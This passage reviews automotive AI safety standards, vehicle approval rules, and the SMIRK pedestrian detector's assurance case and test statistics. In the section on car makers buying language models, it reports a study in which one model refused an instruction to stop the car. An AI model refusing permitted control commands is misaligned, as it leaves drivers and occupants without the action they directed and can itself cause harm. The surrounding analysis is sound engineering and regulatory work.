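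The evidence on robustness testing is better. It includes the April 2026 risk assessment and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), which reports that ISO/PAS 8800 lists "robustness testing" and "adversarial testing" among its methods for value alignment. Value alignment means that an AI system behaves according to human values and the intent behind the system. The document's introduction also refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. None of these accounts mentions a minimum robust accuracy or certified radius. A supplier can therefore cite ISO/PAS 8800 as a reason to test robustness, but has to justify the kinds of change it tests and the pass mark from its own safety analysis.

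### Safety analysis, operation and tools

Part 6 of ISO 26262 treats every failed test as serious. For AI systems, Skoglund and colleagues describe a more gradual procedure. Developers first estimate how the failure affects safety, then look for its root cause in the requirements, dataset or model design, and choose a suitable measure. They aim to be confident that the risk is low enough, not to remove every known error. This suits a detector that will always miss some people, but it also makes it easier for developers to explain failures away.

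Established techniques can help with safety analysis. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a harmful event to its possible causes, while failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each possible failure to its effects. ISO/PAS 8800 also includes an example of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late, and the circumstances that could lead to them.

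Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer has to collect field data, evaluate new risks and review the safety argument at intervals. Missed pedestrians are hard to find in field data, because a detector that misses a pedestrian records nothing unusual. A manufacturer could save the images whenever a driver brakes hard and the detector has detected no one. This would capture some of the misses, but not those where the driver also failed to react.

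Abbaspour and colleagues write that if the manufacturer retrains the detector, someone must approve the changed AI system again before it returns to operation. The rule does not specify how many of the old tests the manufacturer must repeat. Track tests are expensive, so the cost of approval may discourage small improvements.

The last clause covers confidence in tools, including the software frameworks used to build and train models. A bug in such a framework could harm a detector even if its data and design are correct, for example by mixing up labels when it loads images. Only the section titles of this clause are public, and they don't show which checks a developer has to make.

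### The gap analysis and the question of software units

Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, it covers Part 4, on system-level development, and Part 6, on software. Salay and Czarnecki analysed Part 6 in the same way in 2018. Comparing the two analyses would show which of their proposals ISO accepted, but the public text contains only the headings.

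Annex F is about identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, and here too only the title is public. The choice of unit matters because Part 6 requires tests of each one. If the unit is a function in the inference code, such as the one that calculates ReLU, a single image can give it full branch coverage. If the unit is the whole trained network, the tester has to measure its performance on images. A supplier could choose the first definition and report full coverage while showing almost nothing about how well the network detects pedestrians. Both annexes are informative, which means they offer guidance but set no requirements.

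### A case study on battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. They left out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, which may overheat the battery and, at worst, release gas into the passenger compartment.

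Skoglund and colleagues' design puts a simple monitor without AI beside the network. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate if it would be dangerous. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The team took the typical sensor faults listed in ISO 26262, such as a signal that sticks at a plausible value, and assigned the measures against them to the monitor or the network. They stress that the network keeps some safety requirements unless the monitor can deal with all of the network's failures.

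They then tested how the network responds to faulty inputs. The network receives voltage, current and temperature, each as a 64-bit number, and bases every estimate on the preceding 300 readings. In each run, the team fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from the correct data. They left out the first two bits because the resulting numbers might have crashed the program. The other 62 bits, across three inputs and two fault values, gave 372 combinations.

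The effect of a fault depends on how computers store numbers. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the bits after those hold its digits. The software scales all inputs to between 0 and 1, and for most of these values bits 3 to 10 are already 1. The table shows a few worked cases.

| Correct input | Fault | Input the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | bit 11 fixed at 1 | 0.8 |
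| 0.8 | bit 12 fixed at 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | bit 11 fixed at 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | bit 12 fixed at 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 or 0.3 | bit 3 fixed at 0 | practically 0 |

The same fault can therefore stay hidden for part of a journey. With bit 11 of the voltage fixed at 1, the estimates were right until the battery fell to about 44% charge, when the scaled voltage dropped below 0.5. A test with a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

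Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current faults and then temperature faults, even though fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data the most. The network evidently gives temperature little weight, which could not be determined from the input data alone.

Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor needs to detect such faults, but they did not test it. This gap is important because the monitor and the network use the same voltage sensor, and voltage is the input to which the network is most sensitive. If that sensor is stuck, both receive the wrong value. A second, independent voltage measurement would help more than a monitor that relies on the same sensor.

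The experiment also sets no pass criterion, so it cannot show whether the network is safe enough. It tests one pre-trained network at room temperature, and only while the battery discharges, although overcharging happens during charging. The study is more useful as an example of how to divide a system between the two documents. Its fault injection method would be useful for SMIRK mainly when applied to the weights, since a stuck bit in one of 360,960 pixels would seldom matter.

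### Who sets the target for the component

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW developed and obtained approval for its first Level 3 system, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, drivers may take their eyes off the road until the car prompts them to take over. Werling and colleagues build on ISO/PAS 8800 but object that it assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are supposed to provide this breakdown, but Werling and colleagues argue that neither explains how to do it for Level 3 and above.

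One of their examples shows why it is difficult to break the car's target down into targets for each sensor. Three sensors look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the car fails to react about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters, far less often than the weakest sensor misses a pedestrian. The target for each sensor depends on the other sensors and on whether they fail together, so a camera team applying ISO/PAS 8800 on its own cannot calculate it.

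ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project. According to its introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly.

This is a good reason not to prescribe one miss rate for all pedestrian detectors, since a delivery robot at walking pace and a car at 70 km/h need different ones. But Werling and colleagues are asking for a method, and different applications could still share one. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on metrics, thresholds and quantitative targets, which may help, though they assume the vehicle-level analysis is already done. The critics also have their own framework to promote. Still, BMW needed extensive simulation and statistical modelling to fill the gap for one function in slow traffic, which suggests that the gap is real.

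Werling and colleagues consider the problem less serious at Levels 0 to 2, where the driver can correct most errors and simple limits on steering and braking can prevent the rest. This reasoning applies only partly to SMIRK, because the driver can hardly counteract ghost braking. A limit on braking force would make ghost braking milder but also weaken the emergency braking SMIRK is designed to provide. The SMIRK team would therefore need a well-founded limit on false detections as well as on misses.

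### Models that the car maker did not train

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined proposals to let large language models help control a car. They find the measures in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for manufacturers that buy such a model. These manufacturers do not control the training data, so they can hardly follow a dataset lifecycle from requirements to maintenance, but they can choose a model, test it, give it written instructions and monitor its output. Feakins and colleagues also note that value alignment takes up only a few short sections of the standard.

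The study tested four language models with Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns spoken instructions into driving commands. Each model received 30 instructions for motorways, junctions and car parks. Some answered in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds, too long for steering. One model refused an instruction to stop. General-purpose chatbots refuse doubtful requests as a safety feature, but a refusal can be a hazard in a moving car. The study aimed to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often. Newer models may well respond faster, but the lack of access to the training data would remain.

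A manufacturer that buys a ready-made pedestrian detector faces a milder version of the same problem. It can write data requirements into the contract and ask the supplier for evidence, which the buyer of a general-purpose language model usually cannot do.

### The revision into ISO 8800

ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800, which its catalogue lists as due for revision. On 10 February 2026, ISO (2026) recorded proposals to divide the document into parts, beginning with Parts 1 and 2. At that stage, both were still planned as Publicly Available Specifications.

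They have since become projects for full International Standards. The committee for road vehicles registered two parts of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* on 7 October 2026: Part 1, on definitions and concepts, and Part 2, on general requirements. The wording of the scope has changed slightly, with the new series referring to "AI errors" where the 2024 document lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

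Part 2 will contain the AI safety lifecycle and requirements that apply to any AI technology and any use of it. Its scope also mentions further parts, without titles or dates, that would contain more detailed requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, and examples of applications. Guidance on coverage, robustness testing and software units in a network would fit naturally in those later parts. Registration is an early stage, and most of the International Standards that ISO proposed in February have a 36-month schedule. On that schedule, Parts 1 and 2 would appear in late 2029, about a year before the specification reaches its six-year limit.

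## Related standards and vehicle approval rules

ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, as ISO standards generally are. In Europe and Japan, the law requires an authority to check a vehicle type and its documents before the vehicle can be sold, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal rules, and the regulator can order a recall if a vehicle doesn't. Standards still matter in both systems because a manufacturer can cite them as evidence that it worked carefully.

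### AI in safety functions of any kind

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that applies to every industry. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) explains that the report was written because engineers had little guidance on how to specify, design and verify AI that performs a safety function.

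Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. A detector like SMIRK's belongs to the first group, and Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope to the second. A network that labels training images belongs to the third, on which ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance.

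The report grades AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can check it. The right-hand column below applies the usage levels to a car.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | runs in the safety-related system and can make its decisions | the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system |
| A2 | runs in that system but cannot make its decisions | a network that reports wear in the camera to the workshop |
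| B1, B2 | helps only in development; the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) decide automatically | a network that labels the detector's training images (B1) |
| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | a cruise control network that brakes late, so that emergency braking has to step in more often |
| D | is outside the safety function and kept separate from it | a voice assistant with no connection to the brakes |

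There are also three technology classes. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and check the AI. In Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the AI the properties it needs. In Class III, no known set of methods is enough.

A pedestrian detector is at level A1 and cannot be in Class I, because existing standards require a complete specification and it has none. It is in Class II if the supplier can show that its data requirements, tests and monitors make up for this, and otherwise in Class III. The class depends partly on how convincing the evidence is, so a supplier and an assessor could easily disagree. The small ACAS Xu networks for aircraft are closer to Class I, since a verifier can check them against written properties.

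ISO and IEC are developing the report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, which the report lacks. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 in *Artificial intelligence* as a project begun in February 2025. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance, and a further document will give examples of application. BSI says the joint working group includes experts on AI and on functional safety.

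Engineers are meant to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standard for their industry, which for cars is ISO 26262. A car maker that already follows ISO/PAS 8800 may gain little from Part 1. It could matter more to a supplier that sells the same detector for cars and forklift trucks, because there is no equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800 for forklift trucks.

### Standards for vehicles that drive themselves

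ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of a whole automated driving system, from design through testing to monitoring on the road. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists the British edition as current since 31 May 2025. ISO/TS 5083 replaces ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report that had an annex on deep neural networks in safety-related parts. The new document also has an annex on AI.

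The document gives guidance for systems at Level 3 and at Level 4, where the system operates without a driver. SMIRK is out of scope because it only brakes in an emergency while a person drives. The scope statement, which BSI reproduces, also exempts any system that was in operation or under development before the document was published. This exempts BMW's Level 3 system and probably many systems that will reach the market in the next few years.

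UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers products that operate without human supervision. UL first published it in 2020 and released the third edition in 2023. The standard requires a safety case (also called an assurance argument), which is a structured chain of claims and evidence that the product is acceptably safe in a stated context. The safety case must address a list of topics, including machine learning, and be independently assessed. UL 4600 does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for the vehicle's performance.

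For a pedestrian detector, such a list is useful mainly as a reminder. An assessor can use it to ask what the supplier did about people in wheelchairs or about changes in fashion since it collected the images, but the list does not specify how good the answer must be.

### The next editions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Car makers currently use the second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262. ISO is developing AI requirements separately, in the ISO 8800 series, so new editions of the two older standards may add little on machine learning beyond references to that series.

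Werling and colleagues describe problems that a revision of ISO 26262 could address. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe, so a gap in the description of that function can go unnoticed. For example, if the description doesn't say that the car must slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed is not malfunctioning, and the standard requires no safety measure.

ISO 21448 covers such gaps, but it uses its own terms and work steps, so engineers have to keep two sets of documents consistent. Werling and colleagues would prefer a single framework for Level 3 and above. They accept separate standards for driver assistance because developers can use road tests to show that the errors the driver has to correct are rare enough, for example one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours.

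### UN Regulation No. 185

Earlier UN rules on automation covered particular functions, such as automated lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29, voted for two texts on automated driving systems in general. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the texts have the same technical requirements but differ in how countries apply them. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write it into their own law, whether they use type approval or self-certification. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals.

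Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft, although press reports in June described the rules as adopted. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expects it to take effect in January. Driverless cars will still need approval from individual states, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

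The regulation covers systems that can perform the entire driving task within their operational design domain, which means Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to:

- run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, and have it audited;
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that these test environments are credible;
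- write a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- record safety-relevant data, monitor the vehicles in use and report problems to the authority.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that there is no single performance figure to meet.

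SMIRK would fall under UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars. The regulation's approval tests include a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of the car, and a detector that recognises the dummy can pass without any review of its training data. If the same network were part of a driverless car, the manufacturer would have to argue that it is safe for everyone the car may meet. GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, plans to work on the emergency braking requirements in 2027.

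The benchmark in Regulation No. 185 is a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance from July 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this is a general concept, and manufacturers are expected to explain how they determine and apply it. The regulation therefore does not specify how to derive an acceptable miss rate from the requirement that the car be safe. BMW's engineers also failed to find such a method in the ISO standards. Two manufacturers could choose different rates, and the approval authority would have to judge both arguments.

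In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirements. The definition of "other road users" is also unsettled. It excludes animals, although an annex describes their behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs records that GRVA agreed to explore the proposal further. Perception teams need to know whether animals will be included before they can decide which classes their networks should learn.

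In-service monitoring could reveal some mistakes that an approval misses. The European Commission tested possible warning indicators on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. But a car can calculate these indicators only for objects it has detected, so they would not reveal a missed pedestrian.

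### Machine learning in the UN rules

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement by the European suppliers' association, calls the framework "strictly technology-neutral". A neural network therefore has to meet the same requirements as a hand-written program, and the manufacturer decides how to show that it does. Neuron coverage and robust accuracy are likely to count towards an approval only as part of the manufacturer's own argument.

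This neutrality makes the rules more durable but harder for authorities to apply. A proposal to WP.29 for a group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, states that approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. An auditor can check that a supplier has a procedure for collecting data, but few authorities are likely to have the expertise to judge whether the data is good enough.

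WP.29 set up the informal group on AI, which is writing a reference document. By April 2026 its draft catalogue contained 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, data poisoning, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the catalogue lists relevant documents for each risk, such as ISO/PAS 8800. An auditor who works through the catalogue will probably ask what the manufacturer did under ISO/PAS 8800, so that specification could carry practical weight in approvals without becoming law. The group did not finish in time for the June session and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), asked for an extension to June 2027.

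Retraining is likely to be the most contested point. One text on AI in WP.29's files, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out learning in the field for regulated safety systems. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and have reassessed before sending it to cars under UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, in which authorities would audit an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing and changes. The Netherlands claims, among other advantages, that model updates would not need re-approval.

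The Dutch approach would let a manufacturer quickly correct a detector found to miss people in long coats. But a well-run process does not show that the new network still detects everyone the old one did. The proposal is reasonable only if the process requires the manufacturer to repeat the recorded tests on each new version, compare the results for each group of people, and stop the release if any group does worse.

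End-to-end networks pose a further difficulty because their failures are hard to explain. In October, Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements for such systems before amending the text. Drafts from the second phase of work, which includes this item, are due by January 2029. Until then, a manufacturer can seek approval for an end-to-end system under the general requirements, but the authority has no rule specific to such systems.

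The UK has also raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then go through one audit instead of one for each car model. The UK's paper also lists drawbacks: the requirements are hard to split, the parties might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A detector's performance depends on where the camera sits and how the car brakes, so the authority would still have to test it in each vehicle.

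### The European Union, China and the United States

The EU has had its own binding rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the procedures and technical specifications for approving their driving systems. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

The EU AI Act affects cars mostly indirectly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products, and a pedestrian detector that triggers braking would fit that description. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists vehicles covered by type-approval law separately, and most of its duties do not apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules. These requirements include data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy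 and robustness. A car maker therefore continues to deal with its approval authority, and would have to meet the Act's requirements on training data only once the Commission has written them into vehicle law.

China has made its standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems mandatory. GB 44721:2026 was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if a Level 3 driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside, or at least in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Compliance with rules like these is tested through the car's behaviour, so they apply to a learned driving function without anyone having to examine its weights.

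In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It has proposed 15 possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on verification and validation, and is taking comments until July 2027. The term "machine learning" does not appear in any of the chapter titles.

### Altered road signs and cybersecurity rules

Two documents on vehicle cybersecurity are relevant to adversarial attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard under which engineers list possible attacks, rate their risk and choose countermeasures. UN Regulation No. 155 is binding where countries apply it, and requires a certified cybersecurity management system before a vehicle type can be approved. Both clearly cover an attacker who breaks into the car's network and replaces the detector's weights. Stickers on a stop sign are a less clear case, because the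 attacker never touches the car and Regulation No. 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. The better reading is that the regulation covers altered signs, since its annex of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and a sticker does much the same to a camera. A manufacturer should therefore at least include altered signs in its threat analysis, but it may conclude that the risk is low. The weak results of sticker attacks on commercial cars would support that conclusion for signs, though not for pedestrian detectors. Neither document sets a level of robust accuracy. Signs that mislead the camera without an attack, because they are faded or half covered by a branch, fall under ISO 21448.

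## Building a safety argument from tests, monitors and statistics

A manufacturer seeking approval for a pedestrian detector may have test results, monitor records, thousands of hours of driving and perhaps a few proofs. The safety case, or assurance argument, has to combine this evidence. UL 4600 and UN Regulation No. 185 both require one, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the subject.

### Claims, context, assumptions and evidence

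An argument for SMIRK might contain:

- a claim that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements;
- the context in which the claim holds, such as a rural road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h;
- an assumption that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements;
- evidence, such as test results for human figures that the developers had not used in training;
- a justification, which explains why those figures are varied enough.

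An assessor can challenge each part of the safety argument separately. Good test results at noon don't support a claim about dusk, because the context is different. If the hazard analysis wrongly left out people lying on the road, SMIRK could meet every requirement and still run someone over.

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that splits a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams also draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

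### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety argument while the learned component is still in development. Each of the six stages ends with a template argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence.

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. Other components or a human may take on some of them.
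2. Requirements: the team turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness. Experts review the limits, or the team simulates a component that just meets them and checks whether the whole system would be safe.
3. Data: the team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then produces separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Model learning: the developers train and compare models, test them on the internal set and record the reasons for their choices.
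5. Verification: people who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, proof or both. The developers must never have seen the verification data.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the system, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. They also predict its wrong outputs and design the system to stay safe despite them.

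A problem at one stage can require the team to return to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the detector misses children, the team may need new data or a new requirement.

Accurate labels matter because testers measure every error rate against them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye images in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

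AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so it does not explain how to derive a component's target from the car's. Teams must also work out for themselves how to show that the test platform is representative and that the component stays safe in operation.

### SMIRK's requirements, data and detector

Borg and colleagues believe that SMIRK is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers. Besides the limits on misses and false detections, the detector has to:

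- identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres;
- locate them to within 50 centimetres;
- process ten images per second;
- miss a person no more than once in any five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences.

It must also work for any upright pose, size or appearance. The team took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of collisions, and checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests.

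A script produced the 185 gigabytes of image data in the simulator. Half of the human figures are men, 37.5% are women and 12.5% are children. The team based these shares on fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden but increased the share of women to reduce possible bias. Five geometric shapes represent objects that must not trigger braking. Of these shapes, the development data included only cylinders, and the team kept the spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids for testing.

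The detector is a small version of YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters. After training, the team set its confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave about one false detection per thousand images on part of the development data.

When the detector reports a person, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single shape changed the error too little. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape.

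The check is unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than ten metres away. SMIRK never reassesses an object after rejecting it.

### Test results and the construction worker

Engineers at a different company from the model's developers ran the verification tests on 208,884 images. The table shows the results with and without the check for unfamiliar input.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
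|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row shows that it failed in 2.3% of sequences. This is within the 3% limit used in the test report but above the 1% allowed by the written requirement.

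Without the check, the detector exceeds the limit on false detections. Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct detections of people, about nine for every false one it removed. All 2,762 were within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to brake.

The verification data contained three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Of the wrongly rejected images, 2,546 show the construction worker. All three figures went through the same 616 scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 images within 50 metres. On that basis, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of these images, the child in 0.9% and the businesswoman in at most 0.3%. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is within the 7% limit, but the rate for the worker exceeds it. The difference also casts doubt on whether SMIRK meets the requirement to identify pedestrians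 regardless of appearance. The likely cause is that the worker's clothing differs from that of the three figures in the training data.

Borg and colleagues focus on children, whom they call the most troublesome group. The detector missed children mainly beyond 80 metres, which is outside the range the requirements cover.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. SMIRK never braked for a shape. Repeating all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% gave no unexpected results.

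The 25 scenarios were meant to include every pair of test conditions, but they can't, because six appearances and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a person walking or running straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision.

The construction worker appears in four scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all of them. This is weak evidence that the wrongful rejections are harmless. If the rejections prevented braking in one encounter out of five, SMIRK would still pass four independent tests 41% of the time.

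### Limits that the SMIRK team admits

The simulated world contains only what Borg and colleagues put there, so the detector was exposed to very few things that are not pedestrians. They don't know how to specify such negative examples when the images come from a simulator. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical signature, and they concede that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

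People partly outside the image were harder to detect. The detector found 84% of them by itself and 78% with the check. The team recorded this weakness, along with the one for distant children, in the log of wrong outputs that AMLAS requires.

The team has not analysed how far the argument would apply to a real vehicle, but expects the data and deployment stages to change the most. SMIRK also works alone, whereas a production car has several assistance systems that share sensors and brakes.

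The industry partners did not want their names attached to anything that could suggest liability, so the team removed from the documentation most of the information about who had contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens the validity of the work.

### When a monitor can take over responsibility

SMIRK's check is a runtime monitor, which checks a learned component in operation and can override or reject its output. A simple monitor, like the one in the battery design by Skoglund and colleagues, is appealing because engineers can assign the strict safety requirements to it and develop it with established methods.

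As in the battery case, the learned component keeps some of those requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure. SMIRK's monitor can prevent ghost braking, but it starts only when the detector reports a person. It therefore cannot catch missed pedestrians, and the detector must meet the requirements for those on its own.

A monitor that catches only some failures can still help. If a detector fails dangerously in one encounter out of 1,000 and the target is one in 10,000, the monitor has to catch at least 90% of these failures. The car also needs a safe response to each alarm, and a driverless car can't leave the braking to a driver as SMIRK can.

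SMIRK's published counts make it possible to calculate both kinds of monitor error.

| Monitor error | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: correct detections within 50 m that the check rejected | 20 of 57,877 (0.03%) | 2,762 of 86,847 (3.2%) |
| Missed errors: false detections within 80 m that the check accepted | 13 of 444 (2.9%) | 23 of 330 (7.0%) |

The missed errors are less serious than they look, because the check rejected every shape and most of the false detections it accepted were real people with badly fitting rectangles. The false alarms are more worrying, because their rate was about 90 times higher in the verification data than in the internal test. Both sets used figures that were absent from training, so a low false alarm rate for one group of new people did not guarantee a low rate for another.

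Mohseni and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of error detector. The first estimates how uncertain the network is, for example by running it many times with random parts switched off. The second predicts mistakes on familiar kinds of input or withholds doubtful answers. The third looks for unfamiliar input, as SMIRK's check does.

Estimating uncertainty can take too long for emergency braking. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering system that needs 128 runs per image. At SMIRK's median processing time of 22 milliseconds, 128 successive runs would take 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h would travel about 55 metres.

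Redundancy is another safeguard. If the car brakes only when two of three sensors agree, one sensor's mistake can neither cause nor prevent braking. This works best if the sensors fail on different occasions. SMIRK's detector and its check use the same camera, so glare could affect both.

Memory can also compensate for brief errors. Hawkins and colleagues suggest ignoring short gaps in detection, because people do not suddenly disappear. Under SMIRK's rule, by contrast, a single wrongful rejection prevents braking for the rest of the encounter.

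### How many trials without a failure are enough

Suppose a car fails to brake with probability p in each encounter with a pedestrian, and the encounters are independent. The probability of no failure in n encounters is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

A run of 1,000 encounters without a failure gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, such a run would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and each failure raises the number of encounters needed.

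| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |

SMIRK detected the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 11% on its miss rate (the approximation 3/n is slightly too high for so few trials). Even this bound is generous, because it holds only if the trials are a random sample of the encounters the car will have, and the team chose its scenarios to cover particular combinations.

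### Why video frames are not separate trials

At ten images per second, consecutive images show almost the same scene. If the detector misses a person in one, it will probably miss them in the next. The SMIRK team therefore kept all images from one video sequence together when dividing the development data.

The verification data contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from only 1,848 scenarios. If the detector had made no mistakes, the upper bound on its miss rate would be one in about 68,000 when counting images, but one in about 616 when counting scenarios.

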